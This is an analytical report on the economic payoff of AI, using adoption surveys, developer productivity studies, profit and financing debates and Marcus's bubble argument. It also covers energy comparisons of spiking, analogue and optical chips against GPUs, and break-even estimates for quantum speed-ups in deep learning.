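AI use in companies is widespread but limited. The 88% figure includes any organization that reported using AI in at least one part of its business. The share using AI agents at scale was below 10% in nearly every business function and reached only 24% in software engineering at technology companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all.

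Even if models stopped improving now, companies could still spend years finding uses for the ones they have.

### Why more code has led to few more products

Even where people use AI heavily, much of the gain can disappear before it reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later output. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, produced much more code but only slightly more finished software:

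| Type of output | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified formula with equal weights shows the effect:

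*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

*X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and *Y* is finished output, and all three start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. A model can raise output beyond that if it takes over some of the reviewing as well as writing code faster.

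Review doesn't always seem to suffer when output rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But a pull request is several steps from a product that somebody uses.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and the data fit both explanations. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, where some of the largest gains could be.

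### Productivity and profits

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has examined company accounts for a payoff from AI. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* reports "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside technology. According to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026), profit margins and revenue per worker appear flat across the S&P 500, a list of large US companies, excluding the seven technology giants. Slok also thinks many of these companies now see AI spending as a cost that reduces their margins.

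However, flat margins are weak evidence that AI has had no effect. If competitors all use AI to cut costs, they may have to cut prices too, so the benefit goes to their customers. Lower prices can also hide an increase in output per worker when output is measured by revenue. Some of the trends are also older than the technology. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) points out that health care margins have halved since 2015, a decline that started years before ChatGPT.

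Stanford HAI reports that US productivity, which official statistics adjust for price changes, grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggests that this may be an early effect of AI, but Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on national productivity and think the recent increase probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Both views are compatible with Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), which reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few US industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink.

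One explanation for the small effects is that new technology takes time to pay off. Companies first have to buy software, train staff and reorganize work, which raises costs before output. Measured productivity therefore dips before it climbs, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Fortune (2026) reports that Slok recalled Robert Solow's 1980s quip that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Slok accepts that AI may follow the same path, but adds, "Maybe not." In a later article, Fortune (2026) lists the obstacles Slok sees outside technology: regulation, data protection and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work.

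The J-curve is plausible, but almost any disappointing figure fits it. A better test is whether companies that invest more in adapting to AI gain more from it. A study of 12,000 European firms, summarized by Stanford HAI, offers some support for the J-curve. It found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4%, and that firms that spent more on training gained more. However, a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries found widespread use but little gain in productivity so far.

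Productivity statistics also miss most of the value of free services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked US users how much they would have to be paid to give up all generative AI for a month. In early 2026 the average was $125, which for 115 million users comes to about $172 billion a year, up from $112 billion in 2025. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. The study supports the view that AI is worth more to people than its sales suggest, but companies can't use that extra value to buy new chips.

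### Marcus's financial argument

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, a post published on November 13, 2026, Marcus (2026) questions whether AI companies can pay for those chips out of their own earnings. He argues that the leading companies train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a lead for long. He says competition pushes prices down while training and running models stays expensive, which leaves little room for profit. As an example of these expenses, he cites a reported cost of $10 billion to develop the Claude 5.5 models. He also takes the recent fall in share prices as a sign that a bubble is bursting. Nvidia had lost 29% in six months, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had lost 54%. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

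The claim about profits is well supported. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Share prices are less informative because they reflect investors' expectations and can fall while sales rise. Four days after Marcus's post, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

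Another critic, Zitron (2026), estimates in *AI Is Slowing Down* that the industry needs $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030. The estimate rests partly on plans for 190 gigawatts of data centers. Building all of them would cost $15 trillion to $19 trillion, at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. But companies can cancel plans if customers don't appear, so the industry won't necessarily have to spend that much.

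Marcus's argument and the argument from breadth could both be right. The competition that hurts developers also makes AI cheaper for everyone else, so its use could keep spreading even if some developers failed. Research on the most advanced models would be more vulnerable, because it depends on outside money. Fortune (2026) reports that the five biggest cloud companies issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, about four times their annual average over the previous five years. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could cause lenders to pull back suddenly and lead to a long slump in investment.

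### Spread and improvement

Carollo and colleagues describe three characteristics of a general purpose technology, the kind that raises productivity across an economy for many years: it spreads widely, it leads to related inventions, and the core technology keeps improving. In the argument from breadth, the first two are evidence for the third. Those two characteristics show that existing abilities have a lot of room to spread, but they are only indirect evidence that the best models will keep getting better. For example, revenue from applications can pay for research, but the research may still fail.

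Use of Waymo has grown without a visible improvement in performance. Its weekly rides rose from around 450,000 in late 2025 to more than half a million a year later, while its reported reduction in injury crashes was about 81% through September 2025 and 82% through June 2026. Both percentages are averages over the company's whole record, so a recent improvement might not show up in them.

Everyday use provides better evidence of progress when researchers measure the same kind of work with successive tools. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The gains also followed the release dates of major models. Finished software releases rose the least, but their increase still grew from 10% with autocomplete alone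 to 30% with all three kinds of tool.

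## Measurements of neuromorphic, analogue and optical chips

The applications described so far run on GPUs and other digital chips. Much of the evidence that neuromorphic hardware could do the same work with less energy comes from calculations. Spiking networks use a twelfth as much energy as ordinary ones in some calculations and nearly four times as much in others.

### The usual energy calculation

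In an ordinary network, every connection performs one multiplication and one addition each time the network runs. A spiking neuron sends either a pulse or nothing, so there is nothing to multiply. When a pulse arrives, the chip adds the connection's weight to the receiving neuron's potential. If neurons fire in a fraction *s* of the time steps and the network runs for *T* steps, the work is:

additions per connection = *s* × *T*

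At a spike rate of 6.4% over 10 steps, each connection performs 0.64 additions on average.

An addition also takes less energy than a multiplication. *Attacking the Spike* (2022), a paper on the security of spiking networks, uses common estimates of 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit multiplication and addition together, and 0.9 picojoules for an addition alone. With these figures, the example takes about 0.58 picojoules instead of 4.6, an eightfold saving. For five real networks, the same method gave savings of between 1.8 and 12.6 times. The smallest saving was for an image network whose neurons fired so often that each connection needed almost three additions. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (Lemaire, Novac and colleagues, 2022) estimates the advantage at 6 to 8 times for three kinds of data.

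The eightfold figure has two weaknesses. It is based on an ordinary network that uses 32-bit numbers, although developers often run networks with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. It also leaves out the energy needed to move data around the chip. *Attacking the Spike* mentions this omission but treats it as a reason to expect an even larger advantage for neuromorphic chips.

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. On the chip technology they analysed, an addition takes about 0.05 picojoules, while sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes about 3. They based the spike figure on Loihi, Intel's first neuromorphic research chip, and it includes the energy for sending each spike's routing information. Sending one bit of an ordinary number in a steady stream takes only 0.25 picojoules.

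In the example, delivering 0.64 spikes takes 1.9 picojoules, and the additions take 0.03 picojoules. An ordinary network can carry the same information in a 4-bit number, which takes 1.0 picojoule to deliver. The spiking network uses more energy once data movement is included.

### Matching spiking networks with quantized ones

The 4-bit figure comes from how Yan and colleagues made their comparison fair. Over *T* steps, a neuron can fire from 0 to *T* times, so its output has *T* + 1 possible values. A quantized network, which stores its numbers in few bits, needs log₂(*T* + 1) bits, rounded up, to represent them. Three steps correspond to 2 bits, and 15 steps to 4 bits.

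They also prove that a quantized network can compute the same thing as a spiking network with the same layers and weights, if the spiking neurons don't leak and each neuron's input at every step stays between zero and the threshold. A neuron's total number of spikes is then the weighted input divided by the threshold, rounded down, which a quantized network can calculate in a single pass.

The twin has an advantage because binary notation is compact. To send the number 15, a spiking neuron fires 15 times in 15 steps, while its twin sends the four bits 1111. If data movement were the only cost, the two would use equal energy when:

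3 × *s* × *T* = 0.25 × ⌈log₂(*T* + 1)⌉

For five steps, this gives a break-even spike rate of 5%. The full calculation also includes arithmetic, weight fetches, and reads and writes of each neuron's potential, which raises the rate to 5.7%. The paper's summary gives 6.4% for networks that run for 5 to 10 steps. Above that rate, the quantized network is more efficient.

Yan and colleagues then recorded how often neurons fired in working networks and put the rates into their formulas. The table shows results for VGG16, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The quantized twin's accuracy was within half a percentage point in every row.

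| Time steps | Accuracy of spiking network | Spike rate | Energy relative to quantized twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 6.4% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |
| 8 | 92.9% | 8.5% | 1.97 |

The spiking network used less energy than its twin only at three steps, where it saved about 1% and its accuracy was about ten points lower than in longer runs. (The ratio falls slightly at eight steps because the twin needs a fourth bit.) On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the spiking network used more energy at every run length.

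Language models are a harder case because their neurons fire in roughly 30% of steps. At that rate, sending every time slot, full or empty, uses less energy than routing each spike separately. The energy ratio is then close to *T*/⌈log₂(*T* + 1)⌉. For a spiking version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and *T* = 15 steps, this formula gives 3.75, and the full calculation gave 3.79.

### An earlier argument about bits

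Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* that spiking networks look efficient partly because researchers compare them with unoptimized ordinary networks. They compare *T* time steps with *T* bits to match the amount of circuitry and work, while Yan's group uses log₂(*T* + 1) bits to match the amount of information.

A chip that reads a 4-bit number one bit at a time does four rounds of additions, as a spiking network does in four time steps, and the two use similar circuits. But each bit counts for twice as much as the one before it, so four bits can distinguish 16 values, while four equal pulses can distinguish only 5. Yan and colleagues later calculated the energy use of such a bit-by-bit design. The spiking network used less energy in one of 12 cases, by 0.2%.

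Shen and colleagues propose a measure called the bit budget:

bit budget = time steps × bits per weight × bits per spike

A network with four time steps, 8-bit weights and 1-bit spikes has a budget of 32 (4 × 8 × 1), as does a network with one time step, 8-bit weights and 4-bit spikes (1 × 8 × 4). On programmable test chips, the energy of each operation rose roughly in line with this budget. According to this work, developers gain more by using the budget for spikes with more bits and well-chosen weight precision than for extra time steps. Ishikawa cites one of its results, an accuracy of 96.84% on CIFAR-10 with a 4-bit configuration.

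### How much depends on the price of a spike

Yan's result depends heavily on the assumption that sending a spike takes 12 times as much energy as sending an ordinary bit. Raising or lowering the energy needed to move data by half puts the break-even spike rate anywhere between 3.4% and 10.8%. If sending a spike took only four times as much energy as sending a bit, the spiking network would use less energy in 11 of the 12 image tests, and if the two took the same energy, it would use less in all 12. Several groups are designing chips that route spikes using less energy, so the conclusion about image networks could change.

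More efficient routing would help less with language. With 15 steps and a spike rate of 30%, each value takes an average of 4.5 spikes, while the twin sends at most four bits for each.

A different spike code might save more energy. In one such code, a neuron fires at most once, and the timing of the spike carries the value. Yan and colleagues calculate that this would use less energy than the quantized twin in five of six CIFAR-10 cases, by up to a third, and in two of six CIFAR-100 cases. They based this on the activity of existing networks and did not train new ones to use the code.

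Papers on spiking networks increasingly count the energy used by memory and data movement. *SpikeQ* (2026) includes the energy for reading each weight, sending each spike and updating each neuron. *All in one timestep* (2025) found that memory access took about a thousand times as much energy as the additions. It lets a pulse take one of several sizes, so that fewer pulses and time steps are needed, which improved energy efficiency two to three times. *ShiftLIF* (2026) restricts the sizes to powers of two so that a chip can multiply by shifting bits. It improved the balance of accuracy and energy on four wireless sensing tasks. These gains are useful, but a pulse with eight possible sizes is close to a small quantized number, so spiking and quantized networks are converging.

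Some large claimed energy savings still depend on the choice of baseline. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) calculates that a spiking version of a 2.7-billion-parameter language model would use up to 78.5% less energy than a version compressed with GPTQ. GPTQ compresses only a model's weights and leaves the values passing between layers at higher precision. Some of the saving may therefore come from using fewer bits for those values, which a fully quantized non-spiking network could also do.

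### Training spiking networks

Training with ten time steps takes roughly ten times the memory and arithmetic of a single pass. A neuron's potential at one step depends on its potential at the step before, so the computer must store the state of every neuron at every step and carry the errors back through all the steps. The steps also have to run in order, so a GPU can do less of the work in parallel.

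*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems with large models. Leaks and resets complicate training and make it less stable. If all neurons share a fixed threshold, some may hardly ever fire while others fire almost constantly.

Converting a trained ordinary network avoids these problems. *Fast-SNN* (2023), for example, starts from a quantized network and produces a spiking one that runs in three time steps. Conversion works because the two networks compute nearly the same function, which is also why the energy advantage is often small. A converted network therefore inherits its abilities from deep learning, and conversion would not get past a limit that deep learning had reached.

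### A language model on Loihi 2

Tests on real chips avoid some of the assumptions in these formulas but introduce others. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 370 million parameters, adapted to Intel's second-generation neuromorphic chip. Each weight is zero or a fixed positive or negative value, so the chip can replace matrix multiplication with additions. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, instead of looking back at every earlier token as a standard language model does.

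They compared it mainly with similar-sized standard models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, an edge GPU, meaning one built for robots and other small devices. They also ran their own model on an H100, a data-center GPU. These are the results for one user and a text of 8,000 tokens:

| Chip and model | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
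|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Qwen (500 million parameters) | 15.4 | 839 | 3,861 | 4.4 |
| H100, adapted model | 13.2 | 9,900 | 51,600 | 1.4 |

Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy. After a prompt of 500 tokens, it produced the first word in 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 for another model on the Jetson. For processing input text, the paper reports at least twice the Jetson's speed and about half its energy use, but on a long text Loihi 2 was only 1.7 times as fast and used only 16% less energy.

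Even the writing result is weaker than it looks. The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation, based partly on timing one block of the model. The Jetson ran its models at 16-bit precision, though fewer bits would probably have made it faster. The adapted model was also less accurate than Qwen, averaging 39.6% on six language tests against Qwen's 51.1%, and on two of the six it did no better than random guessing.

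The H100 comparison needs even more care. By the memory formula in the first section, an H100 could read the 16-bit weights of a 370-million-parameter model about 4,500 times a second. It produced only 13 tokens a second, so the software probably limited its speed far more than the chip did. Serving one user with a tiny model is also close to the worst case for a data-center GPU.

If the twofold energy advantage over the Jetson is real, it equals about two and a half to three years of improvement in conventional chips at the slower rates described earlier.

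### NorthPole in a data center

IBM has tested much larger models on NorthPole. Each chip has 224 megabytes of memory, most of it spread among the processing cores, and the weights stay in that memory while the model runs. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran Granite 3.3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 84 NorthPole cards in six servers. It served 28 users at once and gave each a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. With its weights stored in 4 bits, the model's average accuracy score on 19 tests was 56.8, compared with 56.4 for the original.

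The whole system drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 10,300 tokens a second, so each token took roughly 1 joule. Both the speed and the power are measurements, so this is the firmest of the language model results. However, the paper doesn't compare NorthPole with a GPU. At best, an H100 can read 4 gigabytes of 4-bit weights in 1.2 milliseconds. A real system would take longer, but this rough estimate suggests that a GPU may be able to reach a delay of 2.8 milliseconds.

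In an earlier paper from the same group, *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (2024), Appuswamy and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards and reported 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as data-center GPUs at the lowest delay the GPUs could reach. GPUs reach that delay by serving few people at a time, when they also use the most energy per token. An operator who could accept a slightly longer delay would see a smaller difference.

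That efficiency did not carry over to the larger model. The 16 cards produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. The 8-billion-parameter model used about 40 times as much energy per token, although it is less than three times as large. Part of the gap exists because the later figure includes the servers, which draw 3.7 kilowatts even when idle. But the larger model also needed five times as many cards and produced tokens at about a third of the rate.

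Memory is the main constraint. Each user's text has to fit on the chips along with the weights, so raising the maximum length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens cuts the number of users from 28 to 14. IBM calculates that a model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in two racks. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700 cards.

### The SpikingBrain models

The SpikingBrain models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences are the largest attempt to use spiking in language models. Pan, Feng and colleagues built the first two, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, by converting Qwen2.5, an ordinary open model. They then trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, around 2% of what training from scratch would normally take.

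In their best-known result, the smaller model, SpikingBrain-7B, begins to answer a prompt of 4 million tokens more than 100 times sooner than a standard model. A standard model compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. SpikingBrain-7B is faster because it compares each token directly only with nearby ones and keeps a compressed summary of the rest. It ran on GPUs, so the speed-up is evidence for its network design, which other developers could adopt without using spikes.

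In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) repeated the process with a smaller, newer model, Qwen3-4B. They converted it into language and vision models with 5 billion parameters, using fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours in total. With a 4-million-token prompt, the language model responds about ten times as fast as the original. It averages 66.3 on eight tests, compared with 69.6 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

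Losses were larger than average on difficult tasks. The score fell from 62.3 to 50.9 on a test of finding information in long texts, which the new design is meant to handle efficiently. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the best SpikingBrain2.0 model scored 43.3%, compared with 73.3% for the reasoning version of Qwen3.

The evidence for spiking itself comes from a simulation. When the model sends its values as spikes, 64% of the time slots are empty, and performance falls by 0.69%. The simulated spiking hardware used 70.6% less area and 46.5% less power than 8-bit circuits at a clock speed of 500 megahertz. 8-bit circuits are a fairer baseline than 32-bit ones, but power is energy per second, so hardware that draws half the power uses the same energy if it takes twice as long to answer. Spikes fill 36% of the slots, several times Yan's break-even rate, though that threshold applies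 to networks that count spikes, and the first SpikingBrain models could also use more compact codes.

### A common benchmark

The results of these projects are hard to compare because each chose its own task, baseline and method of measurement. Yik and colleagues (2025), a large group from universities and companies, set out to fix this in *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems*. The algorithm part of NeuroBench runs on any computer and records a network's accuracy, its memory use, how often its neurons are active, and how many multiplications and additions it performs. The system part measures speed and energy use on actual hardware.

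Counting operations separately from measuring chips lets researchers compare networks before suitable hardware exists, but Yan's calculations show that the counts can be a misleading substitute for energy use. NeuroBench's first tasks were also small, such as learning new spoken keywords from a few examples, detecting objects with a camera that reports only changes, and recognizing a place from its background sound. These tasks suit the chips that companies now sell, but they don't show how neuromorphic hardware would handle a large language model.

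### Analogue and optical processors

Analogue chips bring memory and computing even closer together by doing the arithmetic in the memory itself. They store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each device is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. Currents that meet on a shared wire add up, so a grid of devices can multiply the inputs by a whole matrix of weights in one step, without fetching any weights. The result is slightly inaccurate because the devices are noisy and their conductance drifts over time. The chip also has to convert the result back into digital form.

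In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt for their analogue chip. An H100's specifications work out to about 2.8 trillion at 8-bit precision. Five of the IBM chips ran most of a speech recognition network with 45 million weights, at nearly the accuracy of the software version. At 9 million weights per chip, an 8-billion-parameter model would need almost 900 chips.

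Optical processors represent numbers as the strength of light beams and multiply them as the light passes through the chip. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an image classifier, a language network and a program that plays Atari games on a processor from the company Lightmatter. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second at close to 16-bit precision, using about 80 watts in total. That precision was an advance for optical computing, but the processor performed 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, while an H100 is rated at about 1.4 trillion. Multiplying with light takes little energy, but converting numbers into light and back takes a lot, and the weights still come from electronic memory.

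### Products on sale in 2026

Companies sell neuromorphic chips mainly for small devices that monitor sensors. BrainChip's website lists recognizing keywords and voice commands, detecting objects in images, and spotting anomalies in sensor readings. In *Heterogeneous Computing in Space*, its chief development officer, Tapson (2026), also argues for using the chips on spacecraft, which have limited power, carrying capacity and bandwidth for sending data to Earth. In Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026), Innatera co-founder Sumeet Kumar discusses the company's neuromorphic microcontrollers, small chips that process sensor data inside a device.

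Energy use explains this choice of market. A microphone in a quiet room or a camera pointed at an empty corridor produces little new information, so neurons rarely need to fire. At a spike rate of 1% over five steps, sending the spikes takes 0.15 picojoules per connection by Yan's figures, a fifth of what the quantized twin needs to send its 3-bit numbers. These devices also run small networks that fit in the chip's own memory. They serve one user and respond to one event at a time, so a GPU can't spread the energy used to fetch weights over many users.

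Conventional chips can achieve some of the same energy savings by sleeping until a simple circuit detects a sound or movement. In 2023, Shen and colleagues noted that spiking networks were still rare in phones and wearable devices, despite their reputation for low power. The evidence for today's products comes largely from the companies themselves, so buyers need independent tests against low-power digital chips doing the same job.

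### What training a large model would take

The advantage of keeping weights beside the processor mostly disappears in training, because a GPU then uses each weight many times before fetching it again. Reading a long prompt is similar. In the Loihi 2 experiment, the H100 read a 16,000-token prompt 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used about a quarter of the energy per token.

Training a model also takes far more memory than running it. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. An 8-billion-parameter model then needs 128 gigabytes, plus more for the intermediate values used in backpropagation. Two H100s could hold the 128 gigabytes, but so much data would fill more than 570 NorthPole chips. IBM also designed NorthPole only to run models that are already trained.

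Precision is another obstacle. Loihi 2 normally stores weights in 8 bits, which allows 256 values. Training changes each weight by very small amounts, and a change much smaller than the gap between adjacent values would be lost to rounding. Programmers can combine several 8-bit connections into a more precise one, but that uses more of the chip's limited memory.

The large models in these experiments still depend on GPUs for training. Pan, Feng and colleagues used hundreds of them for the first SpikingBrain models, and IBM needed eight H100s for two weeks just to adapt Granite to NorthPole's lower precision. Peddie (2026) writes in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one.

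## Calculations of when quantum computers could speed up deep learning

A quantum computer carries out each operation far more slowly than a GPU, so it can solve a problem faster only if it needs far fewer operations. For many quantum algorithms, researchers know how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. They can therefore estimate how large a problem must be before a quantum computer would finish first, even if no existing machine can run the algorithm.

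### Three conditions for a speed-up

Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, compare a quantum computer with a conventional one of the same price, not with the largest supercomputer. The two machines break even at the problem size *N* where:

*C*(*N*) = *S* × *Q*(*N*)

*C*(*N*) is the number of steps the best conventional algorithm takes, and *Q*(*N*) is the number the quantum algorithm takes. *S*, the slowdown, is the number of operations the conventional computer completes in the time the quantum computer takes to complete one.

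Gundlach and colleagues apply this model to deep learning and add a time limit. (Neil Thompson, who led the 2020 warning about deep learning's need for compute, is an author of both papers.) In their version, a quantum computer is useful for a task only if:

- the problem is larger than the break-even size
- the machine has enough logical qubits for a problem that large
- the calculation finishes within a month, or about a year for a complete training run.

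Qubits are rarely the main obstacle for the tasks they consider, because each extra qubit doubles the number of items a machine can index. It takes only 87 logical qubits to index 10²⁶ items. The number of physical qubits is much larger. For the surface code, the leading method of error correction for superconducting machines, they use an approximate formula:

physical qubits per logical qubit = (4 × log(√10 × *p*/*p*_L)/log(*p*_th/*p*) + 1)²

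Here *p* is the error rate of a physical gate, *p*_L is the error rate the calculation can tolerate (10⁻¹⁸), and *p*_th is the rate below which error correction works, about 1%. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, each logical qubit needs about 4,000 physical qubits, so 87 logical qubits need about 350,000. Cutting the physical error rate to 0.01% reduces the requirement to about 900 physical qubits per logical qubit.

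### A slowdown of ten trillion

Choi and colleagues estimated that quantum computers are about a million times slower than ordinary ones. An ordinary processor runs at 5 billion cycles a second and IBM's quantum gates at about 2 million, a ratio of 2,500, which they rounded up to 10,000. They then multiplied this by 100 to account for the extra gates that error correction requires.

Developers train neural networks on GPUs, however, and a GPU does vastly more arithmetic per dollar than an ordinary processor. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use a much larger slowdown, with three factors:

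| Source of the slowdown | Factor |
|---|---|
| Slower individual operations | 10³ |
| Error correction | 10² |
| Parallel operations a GPU performs per dollar | 10⁸ |
| Total | 10¹³ |

They check the total against rental prices. IBM charged $1.60 a second for a machine with 27 physical qubits. At 2 million gates a second, and with error correction reducing the number of usable operations a hundredfold, a dollar buys about 10⁴ logical operations, or 10⁵ if gates run on different qubits at once. An H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations at its peak rate. This is about 10¹³ times the higher quantum figure, which matches the earlier total.

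This is a rough estimate, and some of its assumptions favor the quantum computer. The price calculation treats all 27 qubits as logical qubits, but a single logical qubit requires 4,000 physical ones, so the machine is too small to hold even one. Many algorithms also rely on Toffoli gates, which act on three qubits and take 10 to 100 times as long as two-qubit gates. Other assumptions favor the GPU. The figure of 2 million gates a second comes from an IBM machine whose gates took 555 nanoseconds, while those on a Google machine of the same period took 32. Prices for experimental machines may also fall quickly. A hundredfold error in either direction would not be surprising, so the results below are convincing only where they would hold despite an error that large.

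### Two break-even calculations

Grover's algorithm, the best-known example of a square-root speed-up, searches an unsorted list. It starts with the same amplitude on all *N* items. In each round, the computer flips the sign of the right item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which raises the right one by roughly 2/√*N*. After about 0.79 × √*N* rounds, a measurement almost certainly returns the right item. For a million items, that takes 785 rounds, while a conventional computer has to check half a million items on average.

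With a slowdown of 10¹³, the two machines break even when:

10¹³ × √*N* = *N*, so *N* = 10²⁶

A search that large would also exceed the time limit. It takes about 10¹³ rounds, which must run one after another. At 20,000 logical operations a second, they would take 16 years even if each round needed only one operation. In a month, the quantum computer could search about 3 × 10²¹ items, but the conventional computer would still be nearly 200 times as fast at that size. At today's speeds, then, Grover's algorithm could not finish in time on any list long enough for it to beat the conventional computer.

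Matrix multiplication matters more, because it makes up most of the work in deep learning. The standard method for two *N* × *N* matrices takes about *N*³ steps, and a quantum method takes about *N*². The paper doesn't give a break-even size for this case, but simple arithmetic with the same slowdown does:

10¹³ × *N*² = *N*³, so *N* = 10¹³

The matrices in Meta's Llama 3 405B are about 16,000 numbers wide. At that width the quantum method takes 16,000 times fewer steps, but each step is 10¹³ times slower, so the method is about 600 million times slower overall. Even if the slowdown were overestimated a hundredfold, the method would still be about 6 million times slower. It also gives only approximate answers, and its running time grows in proportion to the precision, so accuracy to one part in a thousand would take about a thousand times as many steps.

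The table shows how much the break-even size depends on the kind of speed-up and the conventional machine chosen for comparison. All the sizes follow from the formula above.

| Conventional steps | Quantum steps | Example | Break-even *N*, slowdown of 10⁶ | Break-even *N*, slowdown of 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | √*N* | Unsorted search | 10¹² | 10²⁶ |
| *N*³ | *N*² | Matrix multiplication | 10⁶ | 10¹³ |
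| *N* | log *N* | Clustering, under ideal conditions | 2 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2^*N* | *N*³ | Some problems in cryptography and physics | A few dozen | A few dozen |

Slow quantum hardware hardly reduces the benefit of an exponential speed-up on an exponentially hard problem, so quantum computers look promising for breaking codes and simulating molecules even on pessimistic assumptions about hardware. Deep learning consists mostly of calculations that conventional computers already do in a moderate number of steps, so a quantum computer could save far fewer steps.

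### Search, attention and clustering

Developers choose many settings before training a network, such as its number of layers and how far to move the weights at each step. They often train several versions and keep the best. A variant of Grover's algorithm finds the lowest value in a list, so in principle it could find the settings that give the lowest loss. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a search would need about 10²⁴ trials for the algorithm to be worthwhile, assuming a slowdown ten times smaller than today's. The largest such search they know of in deep learning ran several hundred trials.

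The method also requires the loss for given settings to be the same every time, because random variation easily makes Grover's algorithm fail. The quantum computer would have to train the networks itself, using either quick access to the training data or a small representative sample. Similar searches could help a reinforcement learning program choose its next action, but only if it had more than 10²⁰ to choose from.

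A search over the weights themselves would be large enough for a quantum speedup, but even a quantum computer could not finish it. If each weight can take only two values, a network with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ rounds to search them. Gradient descent avoids this search by following the slope of the error.

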